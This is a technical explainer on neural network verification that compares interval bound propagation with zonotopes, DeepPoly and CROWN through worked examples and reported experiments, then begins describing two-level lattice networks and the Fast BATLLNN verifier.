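# Box and Lattice Methods for Verifying Neural Networks: Fast Bounds and Their Loss of Precision

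## What a verifier proves and how a box passes through a network

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Testing runs the network on a sample of inputs and counts the failures. A verifier must also cover untested inputs, so it uses the network's weights to calculate which outputs are possible and compares them with the outputs the user will accept. Typical requirements are that an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly, or that a neural controller never commands a turn beyond some angle.

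Finding exact answers for large networks takes a lot of computation. One way to reduce it is to compute only bounds. Interval analysis keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, enclosing the possible values of a whole layer in a box. This is fast but loses precision. The other way is to restrict the architecture. A two-level lattice (TLL) network computes a maximum of minimums of affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), and a verifier built for that structure can be both fast and exact.

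Testing cannot do the same job, however large the sample. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter. In 64-bit arithmetic this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. Searching for the worst image works much better than sampling, but failing to find a misclassified image does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an 8 whose pixels may each change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image was attacked with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an 8. Exhaustive search then found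 an allowed image that the same network classifies as a 2.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a set X of inputs, a network f, and a set C of acceptable outputs. The goal is to prove that f(x) lies in C for every x in X. Papers call the pair (X, C) a property, specification or requirement.

The standard case is local robustness. For an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a robustness radius ε, X is the box centred at x₀ that contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one, so C is the set of outputs in which the true class has the highest logit. With ten classes, checking whether an output is in C takes nine comparisons, one for each wrong class.

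Each comparison is a linear inequality in the outputs. Gowal and colleagues write it as c·z + d ≤ 0, where z is the vector of logits. The requirement holds if the maximum of the left side over X is at most zero, so verification means finding that maximum. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) merges the network and the requirement into a single network with one output, so that only the sign of that output's minimum matters. A verifier that bounds this minimum well can therefore succeed even if its bounds on the individual logits are loose.

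The input set can allow different changes to different inputs. In the brightening experiments of Gehr and colleagues, only pixels above a threshold 1 − δ may change, and they may only increase, up to 1. For a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the first pixel stays fixed, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. This set is still a box, with one side of zero length. Verification also applies to networks that are not classifiers. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verify a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. Their input set describes the possible disturbances of the channel, and their requirement limits the reconstruction error.

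### Three answers

A verifier returns "holds" if it has a proof, "violated" if it has a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside C), and "unknown" otherwise.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a requirement that fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Definitions of completeness vary slightly between papers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every true requirement, while Le and colleagues also expect a genuine counterexample for every false one. A user who has to repair a network will want the counterexample.

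It is easy to write a verifier that is sound, or one that always gives a definite answer, if it doesn't have to be both. A program that returns "unknown" every time is sound. A program that attacks the network for a minute and returns "holds" if the attack fails always gives a definite answer, but it would have wrongly returned "holds" for the image of an 8 that exhaustive search got the network to classify as a 2.

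Complete verification of networks with the ReLU activation function, max(x, 0), is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a bound that is quick to obtain and, if it doesn't decide whether the property holds, split the problem in two and bound each part, splitting again as needed. De Palma and colleagues split on individual ReLU neurons, with one subproblem for the case where the neuron is active and another for the case where it outputs zero.

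A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every case only if given enough time. With a time limit, it can also return "unknown", and how a paper counts those cases affects its headline figures. De Palma and colleagues stop after 1,800 seconds. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a faster relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. They note that their verified error rates may therefore overstate the true ones.

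An incomplete verifier such as interval analysis computes a set that is certain to contain every possible output, and usually contains other points as well. If the whole set lies inside C, the requirement holds. If part of the set lies outside C, the verifier returns "unknown", because the set does not show whether that part contains a real output or only surplus points. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that, for networks with ordinary training, incomplete methods verify only a small percentage of the images that attacks fail to break.

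### The box rules

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the input box and computes a new box after each layer. A box has a centre c and a radius r, both vectors, and coordinate j ranges from c_j − r_j to c_j + r_j.

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. The new box has

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why, write a point of the old box as c + d, where each d_j lies between −r_j and r_j. Output i is then its value at the centre plus the sum of the terms W_ij d_j. That sum is largest when every d_j sits at the end of its range that matches the sign of W_ij, and each term then contributes |W_ij| r_j. Flipping all the signs gives the smallest value. Since the d_j vary independently inside a box, both extremes really occur, and the interval for each single output is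 exact. A convolution is an affine layer with many repeated and zero weights, so it follows the same rule.

ReLU never decreases, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of each interval. This turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3], leaves [1, 3] unchanged, and reduces [−3, −1] to the single point 0. The same rule works for other increasing activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

Gehr and colleagues give a small affine example that shows the arithmetic and a first way to lose precision. The input set is the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The requirement is that the first output is at least −2. The smallest box around the four points is [0, 2] × [1, 3], with centre (1, 2) and radius (1, 1). The affine rule gives centre (0, 2) and radius (3, 1), so the first output ranges over [−3, 3] and the box verifier returns "unknown".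 The four points give −1, 1, −1 and 2, all of which meet the requirement. The −3 comes from the corner (0, 3), which is in the box but not in the input set. A zonotope, a shape that also records linear relations between coordinates, fits the four points closely enough to prove the requirement.

After the last layer, the verifier compares its box with C. "Box" can mean either the bounds that the verifier computes or a requirement that keeps outputs within fixed limits, for example that a steering command stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Classifier robustness is not a box-shaped requirement, because it compares logits with each other and sets no fixed limits on them. Interval analysis can still check it by bounding the difference between two logits. Conversely, a verifier for TLL networks may accept only box-shaped requirements without using boxes to compute its bounds.

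The precision of the bound depends on how the verifier computes that difference. Suppose the last layer computes two logits, h + 1 and h, from a neuron h with range [0, 2]. Their intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], and subtracting these as if they were unrelated gives [−1, 3], although the first logit always exceeds the second by exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer before they apply the box rule. The weights on h then cancel, and the bound is exact. Merging adds almost no computation, but it works only where there is no activation function between the neuron and the subtraction.

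### What the box loses

Move the same cancellation one layer deeper and the trick no longer helps. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons

h₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1),

and the output y = h₁ − h₂. The requirement is y > 0.

On this input set, x + 2 is at least 1 and x + 1 is at least 0, so neither ReLU changes its input. The output is (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 for every x, and the requirement holds with a margin.

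The box verifier starts from centre 0 and radius 1. The first affine layer gives centres 2 and 1, each with radius 1, so h₁ lies in [1, 3] and h₂ in [0, 2]. ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output has centre 2 − 1 = 1 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. The verifier reports that y lies in [−1, 3] and returns "unknown", even though the requirement is true.

The lower end, −1, needs h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2 at once, but h₁ is 1 only at x = −1 and h₂ is 2 only at x = 1. As x varies, the pair (h₁, h₂) moves along the line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2), a diagonal of the square [1, 3] × [0, 2]. The box includes the whole square because it does not record that both neurons depend on the same x. In interval arithmetic this has long been called the dependency problem, and Szász and colleagues give it as the reason naive interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate the range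 of a complicated function.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev break networks into elementary operations, which shows exactly where interval analysis loses precision. Constants, multiplication by a constant, addition and ReLU all have exact interval rules when their inputs are independent. Precision is lost in copying, which sends x to the pair (x, x). For x in an interval B, the true image is the diagonal of the square B × B, but the interval rule returns the whole square. Every neuron that feeds two neurons in the next layer makes such a copy, so copies occur throughout an ordinary fully connected network.

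When all the ReLUs in a stretch of network are active, as they are here, two consecutive affine layers are equivalent to one with the matrix W₂W₁, so the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r. The box rule gives |W₂||W₁|r. In the example, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0 while |W₂||W₁| = 1 + 1 = 2. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the first expression, but their sizes are added in the second, so looseness (how much wider the bounds are than the true range) grows where a network relies on cancellation. If all the weights are nonnegative, nothing cancels and the box gives the exact range of every output, even with ReLUs between the layers. Trained networks rarely have only nonnegative weights, and the excess width multiplies over many layers. Le and colleagues observe that box bounds often become vacuous on deep networks.

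A lower bound of −1 is not a sign that anything is wrong with the network, as a second example shows. This network has the same h₁, but h₂ is now ReLU(1 − x), and the output is still h₁ − h₂. Both ReLUs are again active throughout, so the output is (x + 2) − (1 − x) = 2x + 1.

| | ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the first hidden neuron | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
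| Interval for the second hidden neuron | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Box bounds on the output | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| True range of the output | always 1 | [−1, 3] |
| Is the output always above 0? | yes | no: x = −1 gives −1 |
| Answer of the box verifier | unknown | unknown |

The two networks produce identical boxes at every layer, although the first meets the requirement and the second fails it. For the second, the bounds are exact. A box verifier returns "unknown" for both, so the user needs a counterexample or a tighter method to distinguish them. For the first network, a zonotope or a linear relaxation (which bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier values) would represent h₁ and h₂ as x + 2 and x + 1, giving a difference of 1. Splitting the input into smaller boxes also works. If [−1, 1] is split into three equal pieces, the box bounds on the first network's output shrink to [1/3,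 5/3] on each piece, which proves y > 0.

Dependencies can also be lost before the first layer, when the input set is a box but the real disturbance has a different shape. In the radio decoder of Le and colleagues, an error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. A box that gives each coordinate its own interval also contains signals whose symbols turn by different angles, which this error never produces. Le and colleagues instead placed the rotation in front of the decoder as an extra linear layer with only two uncertain numbers. This lowered the median certified error for their large decoder from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases they could certify as safe rose from 19 to 192, on networks trained in the same way.

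### The cost of one pass

In return for this loss, the user gets speed. Evaluating a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes one matrix-vector product, or a million multiplications. The box rule needs two such products, Wc and |W|r. A version that works directly with lower and upper ends needs four, because a negative weight turns an upper end into a lower one, so it has to separate the positive weights from the negative ones. Gowal and colleagues therefore use centres and radii for affine layers and switch to the two ends for activation functions. They estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

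The running time also does not depend on how many inputs the box contains. A pass with a robustness radius of 0.3 takes exactly as long as one with a radius of 0.001, and a pass over the 10¹¹⁵⁴ brightened images of the 8 takes no longer than a pass over one image.

Box propagation runs well on graphics processors because it uses the same matrix products and convolutions as the network itself, handles many images at a time, and involves no search whose length varies from case to case. Linear relaxations such as DeepPoly and CROWN need more computation because, for each layer they bound, they go back through all the layers before it. They often start from boxes. For example, the version of α-CROWN that Le and colleagues describe first runs IBP to get an interval for every layer, then tightens the result.

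The final bounds are also differentiable except at a few kinks, because they depend on the weights through products, sums, absolute values and ReLUs. Standard software can therefore calculate how a small change in each weight would move the bounds. Gowal and colleagues use this to train on a pessimistic set of logits, in which the true class gets its lower bound and every other class gets its upper bound. Gradient descent then adjusts the network until its box bounds become tight, so how loose IBP is depends partly on the network being verified.

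### From interval arithmetic to neural networks

Bounding an unknown number from both sides is an ancient technique, which Archimedes used for π. Ramon Moore developed it into a general method of calculation in reports written at Lockheed from 1959 and in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. T. Sunaga and M. Warmus independently developed similar ideas. The method had the dependency problem from the start. For x in [−2, 2], interval arithmetic gives the bounds [−9, 3] for (x + 1)(x − 1), but the exact range is [−1, 3].

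Interval arithmetic also had to deal with the limited precision of computers, because ordinary rounding can push a computed bound past the true value it is supposed to enclose. A strict guarantee needs outward rounding, in which the computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. In double precision, for instance, 2⁵³ + 1 ordinarily rounds to 2⁵³, so an upper bound could come out too small by 1. Rounding up gives 2⁵³ + 2, which is safe. The IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic provides both directions of rounding, as *Learn and Verify* (2026) explains. The resulting proof applies to the network as a mathematical function of real numbers. Xie and Alanwar (2026) recheck most of their reported certificates with outward rounding in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, but state that these certificates do not cover a deployed network running in 32-bit arithmetic,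 which makes rounding errors of its own.

The second source of box methods is the analysis of computer programs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot wanted to establish facts about all possible runs of a program without running it, for example that a variable never leaves a certain range. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) set out a general theory of doing this with approximate sets of values. Intervals were among the first such sets, and *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) reproduces Radhia Cousot's early notes on interval analysis. Programs contain loops, so much of the theory concerns how to repeat the analysis until its result stops changing. A network whose layers run once, from input to output, has no loops, so one pass is enough.

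The 1977 paper describes its theory as a "unified lattice model", but "lattice" there refers to a different structure from the one in "two-level lattice network". In mathematics, a lattice is an ordered collection in which any two elements have a least element above both, their join, and a greatest element below both, their meet. In abstract interpretation, the elements are sets and the order is inclusion. The join of the intervals [1, 2] and [4, 5] is [1, 5], the smallest interval that contains both, including the gap between them. The meet of [1, 4] and [3, 6] is their overlap, [3, 4]. In a TLL network, the elements are numbers ordered by size, so the join of two numbers is their maximum and the meet is their minimum. The lattice of sets is part of the verifier, whatever network is under test, while the lattice of numbers is part of the TLL network's formula, and a verifier can use it without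 abstract interpretation.

Gehr and colleagues applied the Cousots' framework to neural networks in 2018 with a program called AI2, which handles ReLU with a meet and a join. For a neuron in [−1, 3], it separates the part at or above zero, [0, 3], from the part below. It keeps the first part unchanged, maps the second to 0, and joins the results into [0, 3], the same interval that applying ReLU to both ends gives. Because the formulation is general, the user can replace boxes with zonotopes or other shapes and keep the rest of the analysis. AI2 proved robustness properties of 53,000-neuron convolutional networks, and earlier sound analysers did not handle convolutional networks.

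Two other papers from the same year used the bounds to train networks, not just to check finished ones. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presented a method known as DiffAI, which trained large networks with several kinds of abstraction that trade precision against efficiency. Gowal and colleagues then argued that plain boxes were enough if the training procedure was right, and reported lower verified error rates than methods with tighter bounds had achieved. They called the technique interval bound propagation, which is now its usual name in machine learning, while papers closer to program analysis still use the terms interval analysis or the box domain.

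## Boxes and richer abstractions compared on ordinary networks

Box bounds are usually too wide to prove anything about networks trained only for accuracy. Symbolic intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxations give tighter bounds because they express each neuron as a formula in earlier quantities, while a box keeps only a lower and an upper bound. How much tighter these bounds are depends largely on the ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative, since no linear formula describes those exactly.

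### Carrying formulas through the layers

A symbolic verifier keeps the inputs in its formulas, so the x cancels in the earlier example, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), and the bounds are exact.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, give a small network for which symbolic propagation produces tighter bounds than boxes. The inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], the hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(2x + 3y) and h₂ = ReLU(x − y), and the output is h₁ − h₂. The box intervals for the hidden neurons are [17, 24] and [0, 3], which give [14, 24] for the output. The inputs to both ReLUs are never negative, so a symbolic verifier can ignore the ReLUs and simplify the output to 2x + 3y − (x − y) = x + 4y, which has the exact range [16, 22].

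If y instead ranges over [4.5, 5], the difference x − y lies in [−1, 1.5]. Its ReLU is then unsettled because the bounds on its input fall on both sides of zero, so it passes some inputs through and turns others into 0. Yang and colleagues replace the output of such a neuron with a new symbol s, here in [0, 1.5], that has no connection to x or y. The network's output becomes 2x + 3y − s, with range [20, 27], while the true range is [21.5, 26]. Plain intervals also give [20, 27], so a single unsettled ReLU has removed the whole gain in precision.

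A zonotope can keep part of the relation even here. It writes every neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the example, x = 5 + ε₁ and y = 4.75 + 0.25ε₂. Affine layers only scale and add such sums, so the zonotope loses no precision there. For an unsettled ReLU with input z in [l, u], its output lies between two parallel lines, λz and λz − λl, with slope λ = u/(u − l). The zonotope keeps the line halfway between them and adds a new noise symbol for the gap. With l = −1 and u = 1.5, the slope is 0.6 and h₂ becomes 0.6(x − y) + 0.3 + 0.3ε₃. The network's output is then 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.3 − 0.3ε₃, which ranges over [21.2, 26.4].

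The two lines in a linear relaxation don't have to be parallel. The upper line stays the same, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly as setting α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For z in [−1, 1.5], DeepPoly sets α to 1.

To bound the output, the verifier works backwards from it and replaces each hidden neuron with one of its two lines. The sign of the neuron's weight determines which line gives a valid bound. In the example, h₂ has weight −1, so the verifier uses the lower line, x − y, for the upper bound on the output. This gives 2x + 3y − (x − y) = x + 4y, which is at most 26. For the lower bound it uses the upper line, 0.6(x − y) + 0.6, which gives 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.6, and this is at least 21.2. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. It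 inserts the input intervals only at the end, so terms that have already cancelled don't widen the bounds.

| Method | What it keeps for the unsettled ReLU | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Box | the interval [0, 1.5] | [20, 27] |
| Symbolic interval | a new symbol in [0, 1.5] | [20, 27] |
| Zonotope | a line and a new noise symbol | [21.2, 26.4] |
| DeepPoly | an upper and a lower line | [21.2, 26] |
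| True range | | [21.5, 26] |

CROWN uses the same backward substitution, and α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes by gradient descent on the bound. In the example, the upper bound for a general slope α is 27 − α, so gradient descent moves α towards 1, the value DeepPoly's area rule had already picked. In a larger network, the best slope for one neuron depends on the other neurons and on the output being bounded, so the area rule may not pick it, and adjusting the slopes can tighten the bound.

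### What the formulas cost

According to De Palma and colleagues, who represent boxes by their lower and upper ends, computing all the box bounds in a network, including those for hidden neurons, takes as much computation as four network evaluations. They report that computing the same set of bounds with linear relaxations takes the equivalent of a number of evaluations proportional to the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

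Linear bounds take more memory and computation than boxes because of their coefficients. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, a box stores 2,000 numbers. Linear bounds in terms of the inputs store an upper and a lower coefficient for each neuron and each input, about six million numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Convolutions reduce this number because each neuron depends on only a patch of the previous layer, and α-CROWN works with the patches directly. Methods that solve an optimization problem for each bound take even more computation. They solve two problems per hidden neuron, one for each end of its interval, so the computation also grows with the number of neurons.

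In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) timed IBP and CROWN in the same software library. Their networks stand in for slow physical simulations, and an interval describes each uncertain input. On a one-dimensional differential equation, bounding the test set of 900 cases took about 0.05 seconds with IBP and 0.5 seconds with CROWN. Training through the bounds on 500 examples took 84 seconds with IBP and 1,001 with CROWN. On a two-dimensional flow problem, bounding the test set took 3.9 seconds with IBP and 4.9 with CROWN. The gap was probably smaller partly because the part of that network that carries intervals has only one hidden layer, so CROWN has little to substitute back through.

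CROWN also needed "substantially more memory than IBP", though Faza and colleagues give no figures. Both methods are much faster than ordinary numerical optimization. On a simple regression problem, searching for a network's smallest and largest outputs took about 217 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.001 seconds for IBP. These timings also apply to ordinary networks of the same size, but the precision of the bounds does not, because Faza and colleagues trained the networks to produce good intervals.

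### Three radio decoders

For the image decoders of Le and colleagues, which rebuild CIFAR-10 images from noisy radio symbols, a tenfold difference in speed mattered little because only the slower method proved anything. The small decoder has 7,700 parameters and receives 32 symbols, the medium one has 29,100 and receives 192, and the large one has 143,400 and receives 256. Each symbol is a complex number and so adds two input coordinates.

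The radius of the input box depends on the channel. Le and colleagues allow random noise of κ standard deviations and suggest κ = 3 as an example. With that value, the noise gives each coordinate a radius of 0.67 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels and 0.067 at 30 decibels, for symbols with an average power of 1. If the receiver's phase estimate may also be off by up to 10 degrees, the radius for a symbol of size 1 grows by another 0.17. At 30 decibels, the phase error accounts for most of the radius.

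The requirement limits the mean absolute error per pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the error cannot exceed 1, and an upper bound above 1 gives no information. With ordinary training and noise alone, DeepPoly's bound for the small decoder fell from 1.23 at 10 decibels to 0.10 at 30 decibels. For the medium decoder, it reached 0.19 at 30 decibels. For the large decoder, which is still a network of modest size, even DeepPoly's linear relaxation gave a bound above 1 at every noise level.

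Le and colleagues compared the methods on the large decoder with phase errors of up to 10 degrees. They used ten images and five noise levels, and checked each of the 50 resulting error bounds against seven limits between 0.25 and 0.40. This gave 350 checks for each of the two encodings of the phase error, separate intervals and the shared rotation. They also tested a version of the decoder trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input.

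| Training of the large decoder | Encoding of the phase error | Proved by IBP | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | separate intervals | 0 of 350 | 0 of 350 | 0 of 350 |
| Ordinary | shared rotation | 0 of 350 | 0 of 350 | 0 of 350 |
| Lipschitz penalty | separate intervals | 0 of 350 | 19 of 350 | 19 of 350 |
| Lipschitz penalty | shared rotation | 0 of 350 | 192 of 350 | 192 of 350 |

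DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query and α-CROWN about 0.11, on a single consumer graphics card. The times are close because α-CROWN starts with a pass equivalent to DeepPoly and stops as soon as it finds a proof. In this comparison, adjusting the slopes never proved a query that the first pass had failed to prove. Le and colleagues remark that IBP's speed doesn't matter if it certifies nothing.

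The choice of abstraction therefore mattered only on the penalized decoder, and mostly with the shared rotation. The table counts each bound up to seven times, once per limit, so its totals overstate the number of separate proofs, though IBP's total is zero however the proofs are counted.

### How many ReLUs each method settles

Earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues show where precision is lost. They trained seven fully connected classifiers and one convolutional classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits. For inputs, they used the brightening sets described earlier, in which pixels above 1 − δ may rise to 1. They compared boxes and zonotopes, each with and without symbolic propagation, and used Planet, a slower program based on linear approximation and case splitting, as a benchmark.

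One of their measures is the number of hidden ReLUs that a method settles, meaning that its bounds show the neuron to be active, or inactive, on the whole input set. Each settled ReLU is a linear function there, so formulas pass through it without loss. These are the counts for one image:

| Hidden layers | Hidden ReLUs | δ | Box | Zonotope | Symbolic box | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 neurons | 300 | 0.1 | 250 | 294 | 295 | 296 |
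| 3 of 100 neurons | 300 | 0.6 | 105 | 130 | 182 | 254 |
| 6 of 100 neurons | 600 | 0.1 | 289 | 513 | 589 | 593 |
| 6 of 100 neurons | 600 | 0.6 | 106 | 125 | 236 | 493 |
| 9 of 200 neurons | 1,800 | 0.1 | 469 | 770 | 1,773 | timeout |
| 9 of 200 neurons | 1,800 | 0.6 | 177 | 200 | 263 | timeout |

At δ = 0.1, the symbolic box settled 98% of the ReLUs in the deepest network, while the plain box settled 26%. Tighter bounds in one layer settle more neurons in the next, so the benefit compounds. Unsettled neurons likewise loosen the bounds in later layers. At δ = 0.6, many neurons in the early layers were unsettled, and the symbolic box settled only 15% of the ReLUs in the same network. Symbolic intervals therefore work best on small input sets.

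For another image, Yang and colleagues looked for the largest δ, in steps of 0.1 up to 0.6, at which each method could prove robustness. The plain box failed at every step on five of the eight networks. The symbolic box proved robustness at a δ of at least 0.2 on all of them. On the deepest network, it reached a δ of 0.3 in 643 seconds. The plain box took 112 seconds and the zonotope 1,674, but neither proved robustness at any step, and Planet exceeded its one-hour limit per run.

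Symbolic boxes did better than zonotopes, which also record linear relations, because the zonotopes in this experiment discarded those relations at every unsettled ReLU, unlike the two-line construction above. Yang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks with a box as input, symbolic boxes are more precise than zonotopes of this kind, and that adding symbolic propagation to these zonotopes gives the same bounds as adding it to boxes. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about zonotope verifiers that keep a sloped line.

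Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, changes the ranking of the methods. Take x₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + ε₁ − ε₂. Their maximum is 2 + ε₁ + |ε₂|, which lies in [1, 4]. A symbolic zonotope gives this range, but a symbolic box gives the looser [0, 4]. On the convolutional network, which has two max-pooling layers, combining zonotopes with symbolic propagation settled the most ReLUs at every δ tested.

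### Why looseness grows with depth and width

The effect of depth is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, whose layers multiply by matrices W₁ to W_L. Its true output radius is |W_L⋯W₁|r, while the box rule gives |W_L|⋯|W₁|r. For example, suppose there are two inputs with radius 1 and every layer uses the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

After two layers, W² has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so each output has a true radius of 2. But |W|² has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so the box radius is 4. The first layer turns the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The box around this diamond adds corners such as (2, 2), which no input reaches, and the next layer sends that corner to (4, 0). Every further pair of layers doubles the ratio of the box radius to the true radius. After four layers the true radius is 4 and the box radius is 16. After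 ten layers the true radius is 32 and the box radius is 1,024.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define propagation tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the box radius. It is 1 when the box is exact and approaches 0 as the box gets looser. In the example it is 1/2 after two layers, 1/4 after four and 1/32 after ten.

Width matters because a wider layer offers more chances for cancellation. Suppose that two layers meet at d hidden neurons and that all their weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, a common way to initialize a network. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs, and its typical size grows like √d. The matching entry of |W₂||W₁| adds the sizes of the products and grows like d. The ratio of the expected radii is

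√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This equals 1 for a single hidden neuron, about 0.125 for 100 and about 0.063 for 400. Each additional layer multiplies the tightness by roughly the same factor again. A linear network with five weight matrices and 100 neurons in each hidden layer therefore starts training with box bounds about 4,000 times too wide.

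ReLUs change these numbers, though boxes still lose precision for the same reason. A ReLU can narrow an interval or keep its width the same, but it can't restore a lost cancellation.

The digit classifiers of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. For one image with δ = 0.6, the box interval for the score of the digit 7 was 42 wide in the network with three layers of 20 neurons and 233 wide in the one with six. With 100 neurons per layer, the width was 94 for three layers and 2,344 for six, and with nine layers of 200 it was about 438,000. The true ranges also differ, since these are different trained networks, but Planet's intervals for the first four were only 3.6, 2.4, 2.0 and 13 wide, so nearly all of the box width in those four was looseness.

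### Box bounds inside slower verifiers

Box bounds can be useful in the hidden layers even when they are useless at the output. The lines around an unsettled ReLU depend on l and u, so a linear relaxation needs an interval for each hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Computing all these intervals with the tightest method takes a lot of computation, and De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers often use a looser relaxation for them than for the output. Boxes take the least computation and loosen gradually from layer to layer, so they are most useful in the early layers. In the convolutional network of Yang and colleagues, the plain box settled 12,226 of 12,412 ReLUs for one image at δ = 0.1, leaving 186 for a slower method.

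Settled ReLUs save the most time in verifiers that split cases, because each one removes a split. Yang and colleagues gave their symbolic box bounds to Reluplex, an early complete verifier, for 25 robustness queries on an aircraft collision avoidance network. Computing the bounds took less than a second per query, and the total running time fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41. One query dropped from 6,513 seconds to 141, while another rose from 39 to 45. On one query, Reluplex returned "violated" without the bounds and "holds" with them, so at least one answer is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues note that Reluplex relies on a floating-point solver, which can make such errors.

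Loose bounds cost a mixed-integer solver time in two ways. Such a solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The standard encoding gives each unsettled ReLU, with input z in [L, U] and output h, a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is active:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − L(1 − a), h ≤ Ua.

With a = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. If a neuron is always active but the box bounds are too loose to prove it, the solver gets an unnecessary variable and may have to search both cases. Wider bounds also mean the solver can rule out fewer branches. To prune its search, it first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which allows h to rise as high as U(z − L)/(U − L). At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the bounds [−1, 3] allow h to reach 0.75, and bounds ten times as wide, [−10, 30], allow it to reach 7.5.

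Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, measured how hard this makes small networks to solve. The task was to find the minimum output of a network that imitates a known function of two variables, which is the same calculation as bounding an output from below. With ordinary training, the solver consistently exceeded its limit of 1,800 seconds on networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. In a network with three such layers, the box bounds left all 75 hidden ReLUs unsettled. Adding a penalty on the box widths during training reduced that number to between 32 and 43 on two of the test functions, and most solutions then took less than a second. The penalty changes the network as well as its bounds, so tighter bounds on the original network may not save as much time. Another penalty, aimed only at the error from fractional values of a, nearly eliminated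 that error but did not reduce the number of unsettled ReLUs, so the solver still had to branch on them.

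## Two-level lattice networks and the Fast BATLLNN verifier

The weights of an ordinary ReLU network don't directly show which affine functions the network computes or where it switches between them, so a mixed-integer solver has to branch. In a two-level lattice (TLL) network, the first layer contains those functions explicitly. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) presents a sound and complete verifier that uses this structure. On TLL networks, it ran hundreds of times faster than the general verifiers in the paper's comparison, but it accepts only TLL networks and only box-shaped requirements, which limit each output separately.

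### The formula and the network

A TLL network with one output computes

f(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of ( min over i in s_j of ℓ_i(x) ).

Here ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N are affine functions of the input, and each selector set s_j is a group of them. The network finds the smallest value in each of the M groups and outputs the largest of these minimums. A function can belong to several groups.

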